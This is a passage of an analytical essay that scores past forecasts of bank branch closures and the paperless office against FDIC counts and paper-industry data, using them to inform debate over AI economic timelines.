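# Past forecasts that online services would replace bank branches, paper and cash, and what they imply for AI timelines

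## How can an old technology forecast be scored?

Since the 1950s, bankers, consultants and technologists have forecast that electronic services would replace bank branches, office paper and cash. New forecasts followed each new machine, from the mainframe computer to the smartphone, and many gave a date. Some dates passed with little change, some changes came decades late but then happened quickly, and some people mocked the forecasts too early.

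Banks acted on these forecasts. In *How the Future Shaped the Past*, Batiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns (2013) studied American retail finance in the 1960s and 1970s, when the industry came to accept that a "cashless society" was near and inevitable. They argue that firms across an industry invest and set strategy partly based on what consultants and futurists predict. A banking forecast can therefore influence the outcome it predicts, unlike a weather forecast.

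The old forecasts also bear on a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across most intellectual work, treats the speed of economic change after that point as an open question. People who expect fast change argue that very capable systems might remove the usual obstacles by themselves. Doubters can answer with history, such as that of banks, paper and cash. But the failure of a prediction that cash would vanish is only an anecdote. To learn more from the record, we need to know how wrong each forecast was, and in which direction.

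### Capability, adoption and displacement

A technology's *capability* is what it can do in a test or demonstration, before anyone has reorganised around it. For example, a bank's phone app can show a balance and pay a bill on the day it is released. *Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use the new way at all, and it rises as customers install and use the app over the following years. *Displacement* is the decline of the old way, such as branches closed or cash payments lost. It may come later still, when the bank shuts a local branch.

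Adoption includes anyone who uses a service at all, so a customer who checks a balance by phone on Monday and queues at the counter on Tuesday is an adopter. Every customer could adopt the app without a single branch closing, which means a forecaster can be right about capability and adoption and badly wrong about displacement. Two people can also easily disagree about the same forecast because one is counting the app's users and the other is counting branches. The review of AI forecasting reports a similar disagreement over whether sign-ups for AI services count for much or whether the proper benchmark is deep integration into the economy.

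*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) gives the usual definition, which covers both adopting a new technology and replacing an older one with it. For scoring forecasts, the word works better if it covers only adoption, because the broader definition obscures the difference between people using banking apps and banks closing branches.

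### The S-shaped curve

The number of users of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the supply of new users runs out. Hall gives two explanations. One is that some people gain a lot from the technology, some gain little, and most fall in between, so a falling price makes the purchase worthwhile for each group in turn. The other is that adoption spreads like an epidemic, as people hear about the technology from those who already have it. Both processes produce an S-curve, and in practice they probably work together.

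Hall adds that a person facing a new technology is choosing between adopting it now and adopting it later. The money and effort this takes, above all the effort of learning, are spent at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits arrive gradually over years. It can therefore be sensible to wait and see how things turn out. The old technology may also improve in the meantime, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century, when pressure from competitors made them much more productive.

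The standard formula for the S is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In this formula, s(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, t₀ is the time when that share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The ratio of eventual users who have adopted to those who have not is e^(k(t − t₀)). This ratio is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, so it grows 81-fold between those points, which takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

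With k = 0.2, the share takes 22 years to rise from 10% to 90%. It is under 5% fifteen years before the midpoint, 12% ten years before, and 27% five years before, and it reaches 50% at the midpoint. Extending the early growth in a straight line therefore makes later forecasts far too low, while assuming the midpoint's speed from the start makes them too high early on.

Real technologies differ widely in k. By Hall's account, clothes washers took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took less than ten. On a logistic curve, that rise takes exactly half as long as the rise from 10% to 90%. So k was below about 0.055 for the washer and above 0.22 for the recorder, assuming every household would eventually have had both.

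That condition may not hold, because many technologies level off before reaching full adoption. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American farming districts, and described each district by an origin, a slope and a ceiling. The formula above can include a ceiling as a multiplier. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and levelled off at around 90%. Hall attributes this limit to specialised uses that suited other engines. A forecast of a *cashless* society, read literally, implies a ceiling of 100%.

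The S-curve is better for examining the past than for predicting the future. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, a 2017 paper on modelling car technologies, points out that one needs data from beyond the midpoint to work out how long the whole process takes. If 1% of people use a technology and its use grows by about a fifth each year, it may be heading for 20% of the population or for all of it, because the two curves look almost the same early on.

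The formula has two smaller limitations. It assumes a logistic curve, which is symmetric, whereas the Gompertz curve, a common alternative, reaches its fastest growth earlier and then slows more gradually (*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, 2017). The 10% and 90% marks are also a convention. Levinson (2026), in *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, shows that different rules for dating the stages of a logistic curve amount to different choices of percentages. Measuring from 15% to 85% instead gives a duration about a fifth shorter for the same technology.

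### Keeping score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead, and mostly found reasons why it is hard to establish. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The date this came true shifts by decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

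Even a determined effort to score old forecasts leaves many unscored. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, ran one for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055 against later evidence. To be assessable, a forecast needed a technology, a predicted event and a time frame. That is a sensible minimum, but it means the accuracy figures cover only forecasters who made specific predictions.

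For the forecasts about branches, paper and cash, four facts need recording before any verdict:

- what the forecaster predicted, in terms of capability, adoption or displacement;
- who made the forecast, because a firm that sells advice on closing branches has a stake in the answer;
- the date by which it was to happen;
- the statistical series that will settle the matter.

A forecast's score can depend on which data series is used to check it. "Cash use", for example, might mean the number of cash payments, their value, or the stock of banknotes in circulation, and these don't necessarily move together.

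The verdict has three parts. *Direction* is whether the quantity rose or fell as the forecaster expected. *Size* is how the actual change compares with the predicted one. *Lateness* is how many years after the predicted date the quantity reached the predicted level. If it has not reached that level yet, lateness can only be given as a minimum. For example, a change due in 2005 that had not happened by 2026 is at least 21 years late.

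Keeping the three separate avoids the problem with a single pass mark. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes a panel that marked a hundred forecasts Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The two results cover different forecasts and use different pass marks, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how much of the gap comes from each difference.

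To compare sizes across forecasts with different deadlines, it helps to turn each one into an *implied annual rate*, the yearly percentage change that the forecast works out to. Divide the final level by the starting level, take the nth root, where n is the number of years, and subtract one:

r = (end / start)^(1/n) − 1

Suppose a consultant predicts that a country's branches will halve in ten years. Then r = 0.5^(1/10) − 1, a fall of about 6.7% a year. A fall of 5% a year would leave 60% of the branches after ten years. Halving in five years would need a fall of 12.9% a year, so a forecast of "five to ten years" covers speeds that differ by nearly a factor of two. The fair test of that forecast is whether the branches have halved by the end of the tenth year.

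If the number of branches actually falls by 10% over the ten years, or about 1% a year, the consultant got the direction right but the speed wrong by a factor of more than six. At that pace, the halving would take about 66 years. The entry should still be "not yet" rather than "56 years late", because displacement can speed up, as it does in the middle of an S-curve.

One forecast on Muehlhauser's list held up fairly well. In 1980 a forecaster expected world population to grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, or 1.8% a year. The actual total in 2000 was a little over 6.1 billion, or about 1.6% a year, and the world passed 6.35 billion two or three years after the deadline. Scored yes or no, the forecast is a miss. Scored on direction, size and lateness, it is a good forecast with a small error. By contrast, a 1967 claim on the list said that installed power in the European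 Economic Community would grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000. That implies growth of 16.6% a year for thirty years, and the claim would have invited more doubt if it had been stated that way.

Scoring a forecast requires its original wording, and the press is a poor source for it. Dates are lost first, then scope, then conditions. In 1995 the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche predicted that half of American bank branches would disappear within five to ten years. The headline in the trade newspaper American Banker, *50% Fewer Branches?*, left out the years, though the article included them. The next retelling can turn "half of branches" into "the branch", and a consultant's "if" clause is rarely repeated. Where the original document exists, it should settle the wording. Where it does not, an undated quotation should not be counted.

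### Calibration and reference classes

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Testing calibration requires many stated probabilities, so strictly speaking nobody can know whether the forecasters of the paperless office or the cashless society were badly calibrated, though people often call them that.

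Ten forecasts are too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will get five or fewer right about one time in seven by chance. The record of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Muehlhauser wrote, gives some idea of how many are needed. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 predictions about their own work, many with a probability attached. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and the staff had marked 743 as true or false.

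Only a few of the old banking forecasts have firm dates, and forecasters seldom gave odds. A consultant who wrote that branches "will" halve may have been 95% sure or 55% sure. If half of such forecasts failed, that would be a very poor result for forecasters who were 95% sure, but about what we should expect from those who were 55% sure. Muehlhauser found that most of the long-range forecasting exercises he examined also lacked odds. Where forecasters did hedge, they used words like "likely", which different people take to mean very different things. So we can use the record to show that a forecast was wrong, and by how much, but not that the forecaster was overconfident.

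A small set of dated forecasts can supply a *reference class*, a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one to provide a starting estimate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the reasoning behind this method. People who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic, and the remedy is to look first at how similar projects turned out. If, for example, seven of ten dated forecasts of displacement in services had run at least a decade late, someone reading a similar forecast for 2035 would do well to start from the mid-2040s and then ask what is special about the new case. This only roughly corrects the date, and turning it into a probability would require further assumptions.

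A starting estimate based on how often similar forecasts proved right depends heavily on which forecasts count as similar. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1976 study in which George Wise sorted old forecasts into 18 technological areas. The share that proved right ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in the best area.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, which is another reason to score direction and lateness separately. A ten-year correction for forecasts about bank branches would therefore have to be based on evidence about bank branches or similar services, and it would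 be too large if the forecasts used to calculate it were chosen because they were famous failures.

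## Did half of American bank branches close within ten years?

No, the number of American banking offices rose by 13.6% in the ten years after Deloitte & Touche made its forecast in 1995, and it kept rising until 2009. It then fell by about 24% over the next sixteen years. Since late 2025 banks have opened slightly more branches than they have closed.

Deloitte made the boldest of several forecasts by American consultants in the early 1990s. These forecasts are easier to check than most because they include numbers and deadlines, and there is an official yearly count of branches to compare them with.

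### The forecasts of 1991 to 1995

In 1991 Andersen Consulting and the Bank Administration Institute (BAI), an industry body, produced a study called "Vision 2000". American Banker later summed it up as a projection of 20% fewer branches and employees by 2000, but the original was more hedged and contained two different forecasts. Andersen had surveyed 250 banks, along with non-banks and government officials. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Banking 2000* (1992), the respondents expected total branches to fall from about 100,000 to 90,000, with most of the loss coming from thrifts (savings institutions) and bank branches staying at about 60,000.

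Andersen thought its respondents had overlooked mergers between banks in the same market, which would leave the merged banks with overlapping branches. It "would not be surprised to see as much as a 20 percent reduction", so 20% was the upper end of what it expected. The later summary left out that qualification.

In 1994 BAI and First Manhattan Consulting Group again predicted a 20% drop in branches. They also expected the share of consumer transactions made in a branch to fall from 40% in 1993 to 23% by 2000.

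Deloitte followed in August 1995 with a forecast that half of branches would close and up to 450,000 jobs would be lost. Its international arm made a similar forecast for retail banking worldwide. American Banker's *Deregulation, Automation Will Halve Retail Branches Within Decade* reported Deloitte's argument that decades of protective regulation had left banks inefficient, and that deregulation and large-scale automation would now change them as they had changed airlines and telecommunications. Deloitte expected "digital money", in which it included telephone banking, cash machines and magnetic stripe cards, to remove the need for branch buildings.

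Accounts of the deadline vary. American Banker gave five to ten years for both branches and jobs. The Spokesman-Review's *Electronic Banking Will Zap Branches*, a news report from the week of the release, gave five years for the jobs and ten for the branches. An undated abstract, Access Partnership's *Banking and IT*, says Deloitte expected the 50% cut by 2000. The scores below use ten years, the reading most generous to the forecast.

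These forecasts were not independent. BAI was a partner in the first two, and American Banker reported that Deloitte used the 23% figure from the second as one of its assumptions. If all three failed, that is weaker evidence about forecasters in general than three independent failures would be.

Bill Gates, then chief executive of Microsoft, predicted online banks with no branches and low fees in *The Road Ahead* (1995), in a passage kept in Elon University's database of old predictions. He gave no date and did not say that existing branches would close. Such banks did appear and win customers, though slowly at first. In 2005 the government's count of bank offices included "home-banking offices", operations centres that served customers by telephone or computer. Their deposits grew by 39% that year, or $17.8 billion, which implies a total of about $63 billion, or 1% of domestic deposits.

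### What the doubters expected

Brian Phillips, an executive at the technology arm of the bank Norwest, told the Minneapolis Fed in 1992 that technology would change banking only when customers wanted it to, and that people preferred to discuss their money face to face.

The American Bankers Association, the industry's largest trade group, called Deloitte's forecast of a 50% fall "an ambitious scenario" for the time allowed. It accepted that mergers would close some branches, but it expected banks mainly to move from stand-alone buildings into grocery and retail stores. Stuart Feldstein of SMR Research, a firm that studied the financial industry, said the fall might not reach 50%, "but it might get close". When a lawyer raised the community lending rules, Frank Woosley, who ran Deloitte's financial consulting, replied that they would protect only four or five branches in a network of 400.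 He conceded that having to write off the cost of a closed branch was a practical obstacle.

Deloitte reasoned that telephone banking cost about 40% less per customer, so banks would use it as a substitute for branches. Dominic Casserley of the consulting firm McKinsey disagreed, expecting banks to use technology more to raise revenue than to cut costs. He saw direct banking as a complement to branches, one that would increase demand for them or at least work alongside them. If he was right, even very good telephone and computer banking would not necessarily lead to mass branch closures.

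### The count

Each June, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) counts the offices of every bank and thrift it insures. The counts below up to 2005 come from its *Highlights from the 2005 Summary of Deposits Data* (2005), and those for 2009 and 2014 come from its *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* (2015). The FDIC published the 2016 figure with that year's survey, and the FDIC (2025) put the latest count at "more than 76,000".

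| June of | Banking offices | Change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80,473 | |
| 2000 | 84,871 | +1.1% |
| 2005 | 91,407 | +1.5% |
| 2009 | 99,550 (the peak) | +2.2% |
| 2014 | 94,725 | −1.0% |
| 2016 | 91,851 | −1.5% |
| 2025 | just over 76,000 | −2.1% |

The counts vary slightly with coverage. Those up to 2005 leave out US territories, for example, and another FDIC table gives 89,814 offices for 2004, where the series used here has 89,152. That difference of under 1% is far too small to change any verdict.

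A bank's offices include its headquarters as well as its branches. When one bank buys another, the acquired headquarters often becomes a branch. For this reason, branches alone grew by 15% between 1994 and 2003 while all offices grew by 8%, according to *Bank Branch Growth Has Been Steady* (Spieker, 2004). A forecast about branches, taken literally, was even further off than the table suggests.

| Forecast | Predicted change | Implied annual rate | Actual change by the deadline |
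|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen, 1991 | up to −20% by 2000 | −2.4% | a fall of 15% at the very most |
| BAI and First Manhattan, 1994 | −20% by 2000 | −3.7% | +5.1% |
| Deloitte, 1995 | −50% by 2005 | −6.7% | +13.6% |

The entry for Andersen is an upper limit, because the yearly series used here begins in 1994. The 1991 count can't have been higher than the all-time peak of 99,550, and there were 84,871 offices in 2000, so the number fell by at most 15% between those years, and probably by much less. The entry for the second forecast is based on the assumption that the 20% drop had the same deadline as the prediction about transactions.

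Deloitte's forecast implied about 40,200 offices in mid-2005, but there were more than twice as many. The number had risen by then, and it began to fall only after 2009. Between 2009 and 2025 it fell by an average of 1.7% a year, about a quarter of the forecast speed. The halving is already more than 20 years late. At the average pace since 2009, the number of offices would reach 40,200 in the early 2060s, though that pace could change.

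The more modest forecast of 1994 has not come true either. A 20% fall from that year's 80,788 banking offices would leave about 64,600, but the United States still had some 76,000 in 2025, only about 5% fewer than when Deloitte published its forecast.

The decline is larger relative to population. The FDIC's *Highlights from the 2006 Summary of Deposits Data* (2006) gives one office for every 3,309 people in 1995. In 2025, with about 340 million people and 76,000 offices, there was about one for every 4,500, so offices per person fell by roughly a quarter. That is still only half the decline Deloitte expected, and it took three times as long.

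The bankers Andersen surveyed were also too pessimistic, but they came closer than the consultants who disagreed with them. They had expected banks, not counting thrifts, to stay at about 60,000 branches. Commercial banks had 71,547 offices by June 2001, though some of these may have been thrift offices that banks had bought.

### Fewer transactions, in more buildings

The forecasters were more accurate about what people would do inside branches. Teller transactions at the average office fell 45%, or 2.8% a year, from 11,700 a month in 1992 to 6,400 in 2013, according to a study cited by the FDIC and reported by Finextra, a financial technology news site.

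Part of this fall in transactions per office happened because banks opened more offices and spread the same customers among them. Multiplying transactions per office by the number of offices (using the 1994 and 2014 counts, the nearest available) gives about 945 million teller transactions a month at the start and 606 million at the end, a fall of a little over a third. This rough estimate suggests that customers moved much of their routine business away from tellers while the number of offices grew.

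It is harder to tell whether the share of transactions made in branches fell to 23% by 2000, because the teller figures measure only visits, and the share can also fall when people make many more payments by other means. Deloitte was certainly right that the share would fall, so its forecast of fewer visits did much better than its forecast of fewer branches. Its mistake was to assume that branches would close soon after visits fell.

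Banks kept opening offices because they had other uses for them. Spieker, who worked at the FDIC, gave three reasons for the growth: branching laws had loosened, local economies were growing, and banks with more branches performed better. The third reason supports Casserley. Among banking organisations with assets under $1 billion, Spieker found that those with more branches had higher running costs relative to their size but earned much more from sources other than interest. The median organisation with one office spent 68.6 cents to earn a dollar of revenue, while the median organisation with 11 or more branches spent 64.1 cents. Surveys by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that branch location was the most important factor in a customer's choice of bank. A branch could process fewer cheques every year and still pay for itself by attracting deposits. The average office held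 $39.6 million in deposits in 1995 and $64.3 million in 2005, before adjusting for inflation.

The comparison of small and large networks doesn't prove that branches caused the better results, since well-run banks may be the ones that can afford to expand. But bank managers saw the same figures, and a new branch, which cost more than $2 million to open, looked like a reasonable investment.

Andersen's mechanism also worked, but only in some places. The number of branches fell in ten states between 1994 and 2003, including California, New York and North Carolina, and Spieker attributed part of this to local mergers that closed overlapping branches. Elsewhere, growth outweighed such closures. The number of banks fell by about half, from 8,778 FDIC-insured institutions in June 2006 to just over 4,400 in June 2025. The buyers mostly kept the branches, although forecasters in the 1990s had expected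 mergers to remove both banks and branches.

By 2004, the press was questioning whether cities such as Chicago and New York had too many branches. Spieker expected the growth to continue, at least in some markets. The number of offices rose for five more years, then began a long decline.

### The FDIC and Brett King disagree

An FDIC study of why physical offices had lasted, published in February 2015, found "little evidence" that electronic channels had substantially reduced the need for branches. Between 1970 and 2014 the number of offices grew nearly twice as fast as the population, and in 2014 there were more offices per person than at any time before 1977. The FDIC reasoned that offices would have become scarcer relative to the population if electronic services were replacing them. The number of offices had fallen by only 4.8% since its 2009 peak, and the FDIC noted that earlier declines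 had also followed financial crises, including the Great Depression.

Brett King (2015) replied within the week in *FDIC Bank Branch Report Ignores Impact of Digital Channel Shift*, arguing that the number of offices is a lagging indicator, which moves only after the underlying change has happened. King had a stake in the debate, as he had founded the mobile banking company Moven and written a book on how newcomers were remaking banking. He wanted the FDIC to measure how often the average customer visited a branch each year. He also gave reasons why banks might keep branches they no longer wanted, such as community lending rules, bad publicity and the accounting cost of closure. He wrote that banks were on the verge of closing thousands of offices.

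King's figures on branch visits may be too low. He cited Norway's financial industry association, which had counted 24.5 visits per customer in 1995 and expected 1.3 in 2016. For the United States he cited two large banks' internal estimates of 1.8 to 2.3 visits a year. Teller data suggest a much higher number. At 6,400 transactions a month in each of 94,725 offices, tellers handled about 7.3 billion transactions a year, or 23 for every American. Business deposits and customers who made several transactions in one visit explain some of the gap. But in a survey Finextra reported at the time, 19% of people aged 18 to 29 had visited a branch in the previous week. If that week was typical, even these young adults, who visited less often than older people, averaged at least ten visits a year.

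King was still right that the number of branches would fall. Over the next eleven years the country lost more than 18,000 offices, about a fifth of the total. The losses continued and sped up long after the financial crisis, which the FDIC had offered as an explanation.

The FDIC's data were sound, and its statement was about the past, but its test was weak. The FDIC itself noted that looser branching laws in the 1980s and 1990s had increased the number of offices. Technology may have been reducing that number at the same time, and a comparison of 1970 with 2014 shows only the combined effect. The same test now gives a different result. According to Axios' *Banks still investing billions in branches despite years of closures* (2026), the number of branches per American has dropped by nearly 30% since 2009.

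Neither side came close to predicting the pace of closures. In 2021, during the pandemic, banks closed 2,928 more branches than they opened, the most on record according to S&P Global's *US banks' branch closure pace further slows in 2023* (2024). That was between 3% and 4% of the network, about half the rate Deloitte's forecast required, which was 6.7% every year for ten years.

### Net openings in 2025 and 2026

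Closures slowed after 2021, but unevenly. Net closures fell from 1,854 in 2022 to 1,409 in 2023. S&P Global (2024) then counted 439 in the third quarter of 2024, more than double the previous quarter's total. The net loss in 2025 was only about 400, according to the consulting firm Bancography, cited in American Banker's *The more things change* (2026).

The number of branches then began to rise. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an American non-profit that tracks access to banking, counts full-service branches, which are staffed offices offering the whole range of counter services. It recorded a net gain of 71 in the last quarter of 2025 and 50 in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) reports 261 openings and 248 closings in the next quarter, a net gain of 13. Place (2026), in *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight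 quarters*, called this the first sustained rise in 17 years.

The three gains so far add up to only 134 branches, less than 0.2% of the 74,511 full-service branches that the NCRC's *After 15 years of bank closures, new branches are having a resurgence* (2026) counted early in the year. The 74,511 figure comes from a different FDIC dataset than the June count of all offices, so the gap between it and 76,000 does not measure closures. Banks often file their records late, and the NCRC warns that its quarterly figures shift as filings arrive, so a gain of 13 could easily disappear.

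The first two gains also came almost entirely from banks closing fewer branches, while the rate of opening held roughly steady. The NCRC does not determine whether banks changed their strategy or had run out of branches that were easy to close. A single company can have a large effect on the total. TD Bank closed 51 branches in the first quarter of 2026, and without those closures the net gain would have been 101. JPMorgan Chase added a net 128 branches over five quarters and said it would open more than 160 during 2026. Gains are concentrated in the Southeast, the Southwest and the Rocky Mountain states, while the Northeast and the Mideast are still losing branches.

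The kind of branch that banks are closing is surprising given the ABA's 1995 prediction, which looked right for a while. Commercial banks' offices inside shops grew from 3,510 in 2001 to 4,636 in 2006, or 5.7% a year, while ordinary stand-alone offices grew 2.2% a year. But stand-alone offices still made up most of the increase, with about 7,200 added over the same five years, so banks were opening branches of both kinds rather than mainly moving into shops.

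Banks are now closing their in-store branches first. US banks opened only 19 in-store branches in the five quarters to mid-2026 and closed 96. In July 2026 the regional bank Citizens announced that it would close most of its supermarket branches and replace about half with stand-alone ones nearby, according to Kline (2026), in *Citizens to exit in-store branches, build standalones nearby*. Its executives said the change could bring in $20 billion to $30 billion of low-cost deposits.

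The likely reason, which the NCRC draws from the trade press, is that banks put branches in supermarkets for quick, routine transactions that shoppers can now do on their phones. Customers who still need a branch tend to want a private conversation about a loan or their savings, which is awkward beside the checkouts. Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America, described the same shift at its branches, with less transaction work and more relationship work. On this evidence, Deloitte and Casserley were each right about a different kind of branch, because electronic banking has so far been a much better substitute for the counter where people deposit cheques than for the office where they open accounts and borrow money.

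## What became of the paperless office?

Office paper followed much the same path as American bank branches, but over a longer period and with a steeper final fall. Offices used more paper for over twenty years after the date when experts expected them to use less. Demand then dropped so far that American mills can now make less printing and writing paper than they could in 1975, the year of the best-known forecast.

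### What the experts of 1975 predicted

The forecast of a paperless office appeared in BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975), a long article about word processors, which at the time were mostly typewriters that could store text and type it out again. Both of its dated predictions about paper came from Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, though people usually credit the article's predictions to George Pake, who ran the Palo Alto research centre of the copier company Xerox. Giuliano thought businesses' use of paper for records and correspondence "should be declining by 1980", and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

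Pake told the magazine that by 1995 his desk would have a screen and keyboard on which he could call up documents from his files and read his mail. But he said "I don't know how much hard copy" he would want. Later writers left out this doubt. In 2014, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, reported that Pake had thought the paperless office inevitable.

Pake was right about the screen, and roughly on time. By the mid-1990s many office workers had a personal computer that held their documents and, increasingly, their mail. Giuliano missed both of his dates. *Is Paperless Really More?*, an article in a computing society's magazine, cites a 1997 survey by the computer company Wang that found about 94% of business information was still on paper. "Business information" is a vague category, but even if the figure were far off, most records would still have been on paper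 seven years after his later date.

Cost was one obstacle. Infostory's *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still* quotes a 2003 statement from the IBM Systems Journal that digital storage became cheaper than paper in 1996. If that date is right, Giuliano expected most firms to switch at least six years before switching would have cut their storage costs.

In January 1970 the trade magazine Administrative Management made an even bolder forecast, that electronic devices would largely replace memos, letters and business forms by the end of the decade. The forecast relied more on dictating machines, calculators and microfilm than on computers.

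Evelyn Berezin disagreed with the optimists in 1975. Her company, Redactron, had more text-editing typewriters in use than any firm except IBM, so she stood to gain from a rapid change, but she expected a slow one. She recalled that people in the data-processing industry of the 1950s had thought the whole world would move to computers by 1960. She gave no date, so nobody can score her forecast by the same rules, but she correctly identified people's working habits as the obstacle.

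### How much paper people used

The closest measure of office paper is uncoated free sheet, the ordinary white paper used in printers and copiers. Statisticians also publish totals for *printing and writing paper*, which adds the paper in magazines, books and advertising, and for *graphic paper*, which also adds newsprint. Each row of the table shows a rate of change, but the rows come from several of these series and cannot be read as one continuous trend.

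| Period | Measure | Change | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2000 | Office paper used, world | more than doubled | at least +3.5% |
| 1995–2000 | Uncoated free sheet used, United States | +14.7% | +2.8% |
| 2006–2009 | All paper used, North America | −24% | −8.7% |
| 2015–2025 | Printing and writing paper capacity, United States | about −57% | −8.1% |
| 2019–2023 | Graphic paper made, world | −23% | −6.3% |
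| 2023–2024 | Graphic paper made, world | +1% | +1% |

The first row comes from a 2008 article in The Economist that Infostory quotes. The economics blog Conversable Economist took the next two from a book on office paper and an environmental group's report.

The date of the peak depends on the measure. In the United States, the long rise in the use of all kinds of paper had ended by 1999, according to the World Bank study *Measuring the Effect of Internet Adoption on Paper Consumption* (Andrés, Zentner and Zentner, 2014). The Economist dated the decline in American office workers' use of paper from 2001. Sales of office paper could still grow for a while, because the number of office workers was growing too. In *What ever happened to the paperless office?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2005), one analyst expected sales of plain white paper to grow by less than 4% that year, while another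 reported that each worker was using less. World output of graphic paper peaked in 2007, according to the credit insurer Coface. World demand for printing and writing paper fell steadily from 2008, according to a Guardian report from a paper-industry convention, quoted by Longreads (2018).

US mills had the capacity to make 7.7 million tons of printing and writing paper in 2025, down from nearly 18 million in 2015, according to the American Forest & Paper Association, their trade body. Capacity falls when companies shut down machines. The mills ran at 82.8% of capacity in 2025, so they made about 6.4 million tons. That is about 38 pounds for every American, or some 3,800 sheets of letter paper, before counting imports.

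AF&PA reported that this capacity fell below 10 million tons in 2023 for the first time in more than 50 years, so it must have been at least 10 million tons when the BusinessWeek article came out. The country can now make at least 23% less of this paper than it could then, although its population has grown by more than half.

The fall is continuing. Shipments from American mills dropped 8% in 2025, according to AF&PA, and another 10% in the first ten months of 2026, according to PaperAge's *Total U.S. Printing-Writing Paper Shipments Decreased 10% in October 2026* (2026). Purchases rose 5% in October 2026 from a year earlier, but they had fallen 14% in October 2025, so they were still about 10% below their October 2024 level.

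World output has fallen more slowly. *Global forest products facts and figures 2023* (2024), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), shows graphic paper production dropping from 109 million tonnes in 2019 to 84 million in 2023, the lowest since 1987. The report calls this a 10% fall, which must be a mistake, since its own tonnages show a 23% fall. Output then rose 1% in 2024, according to FAO's *Global forest products facts and figures 2024* (2025). PITA's *A slow drift* reports that the decline in Europe had resumed by 2025, when production fell 7.3%.

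Total paper production is a misleading test of the forecast, because almost two thirds of it is packaging, which neither Pake nor Giuliano mentioned. The total would suggest that the forecast failed completely, because the world made 423 million tonnes of paper and paperboard in 2024, which equalled the record and was 30% more than in 2000, according to FAO's *Forest product data*.

### Why computers increased printing first

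The amount of paper an office prints is the number of documents its staff handle, multiplied by the average number of pages they print from each one:

pages printed = documents × pages printed per document

Computers raise the number of documents and, eventually, lower the number of pages printed from each. If the number of documents quadruples while printing per document halves, paper use doubles. If the number of documents then grows by half while printing per document falls by three quarters, paper use drops by more than 60%. Computers can therefore increase paper use in one decade and reduce it in the next.

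The increase in paper use began with typing. Before word processors, correcting a letter often meant retyping the whole page. IBM's 1964 machine recorded the keystrokes on tape, so a secretary could fix the mistake and let the typewriter produce a clean copy. IBM had expected to sell 6,000 of these machines for form letters, but customers bought many more because the machines made editing easy. Easy revision encourages more drafts, and each draft came out on paper.

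Printing then moved to the desktop. The Christian Science Monitor reported that better desktop printers and a strong economy helped push American paper sales up 6% to 7% a year in the early and mid-1990s.

Before e-mail, someone printed a document, copied it and sent the copies round. With e-mail, the sender distributed the file, and each recipient looked at it and decided whether to print it. *Is Paperless Really More?* describes this as a shift from "Print-Copy-Distribute" to "Distribute-View-Print". Printers' share of paper use grew as photocopiers' share fell. Senders no longer paid for the copies, so they had less reason to keep circulation lists short.

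Statistical studies support this account, with some disagreement over the size of the effects. Hujala (2011), in *The role of information and communication technologies in paper consumption*, analysed data from many countries for 1990 to 2007 and found that the internet replaced newsprint and possibly magazine paper, while the spread of personal computers and mobile phones increased the use of office paper. Andrés and colleagues later studied 66 countries over ten years and found that paper use fell faster where internet access grew faster. Their estimated effect on newsprint was large, whereas Hujala's was close to zero. As a check, they also tested toilet paper and other household paper, which internet access should not affect, and found no significant effect.

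The Conversation attributes the growth in printing to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal had led people to burn more of it. Similarly, people printed more as pages became cheaper. This explains the rise well enough, but it can't explain the fall after 2007, because pages did not become more expensive.

The forecaster Paul Saffo came closer in a 1989 essay. He compared the information industry to a piñata, with a thin crust of paper around an electronic core that was growing much faster. He argued that people didn't notice offices becoming paperless because the paper was the part they could see.

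### What people could do with paper

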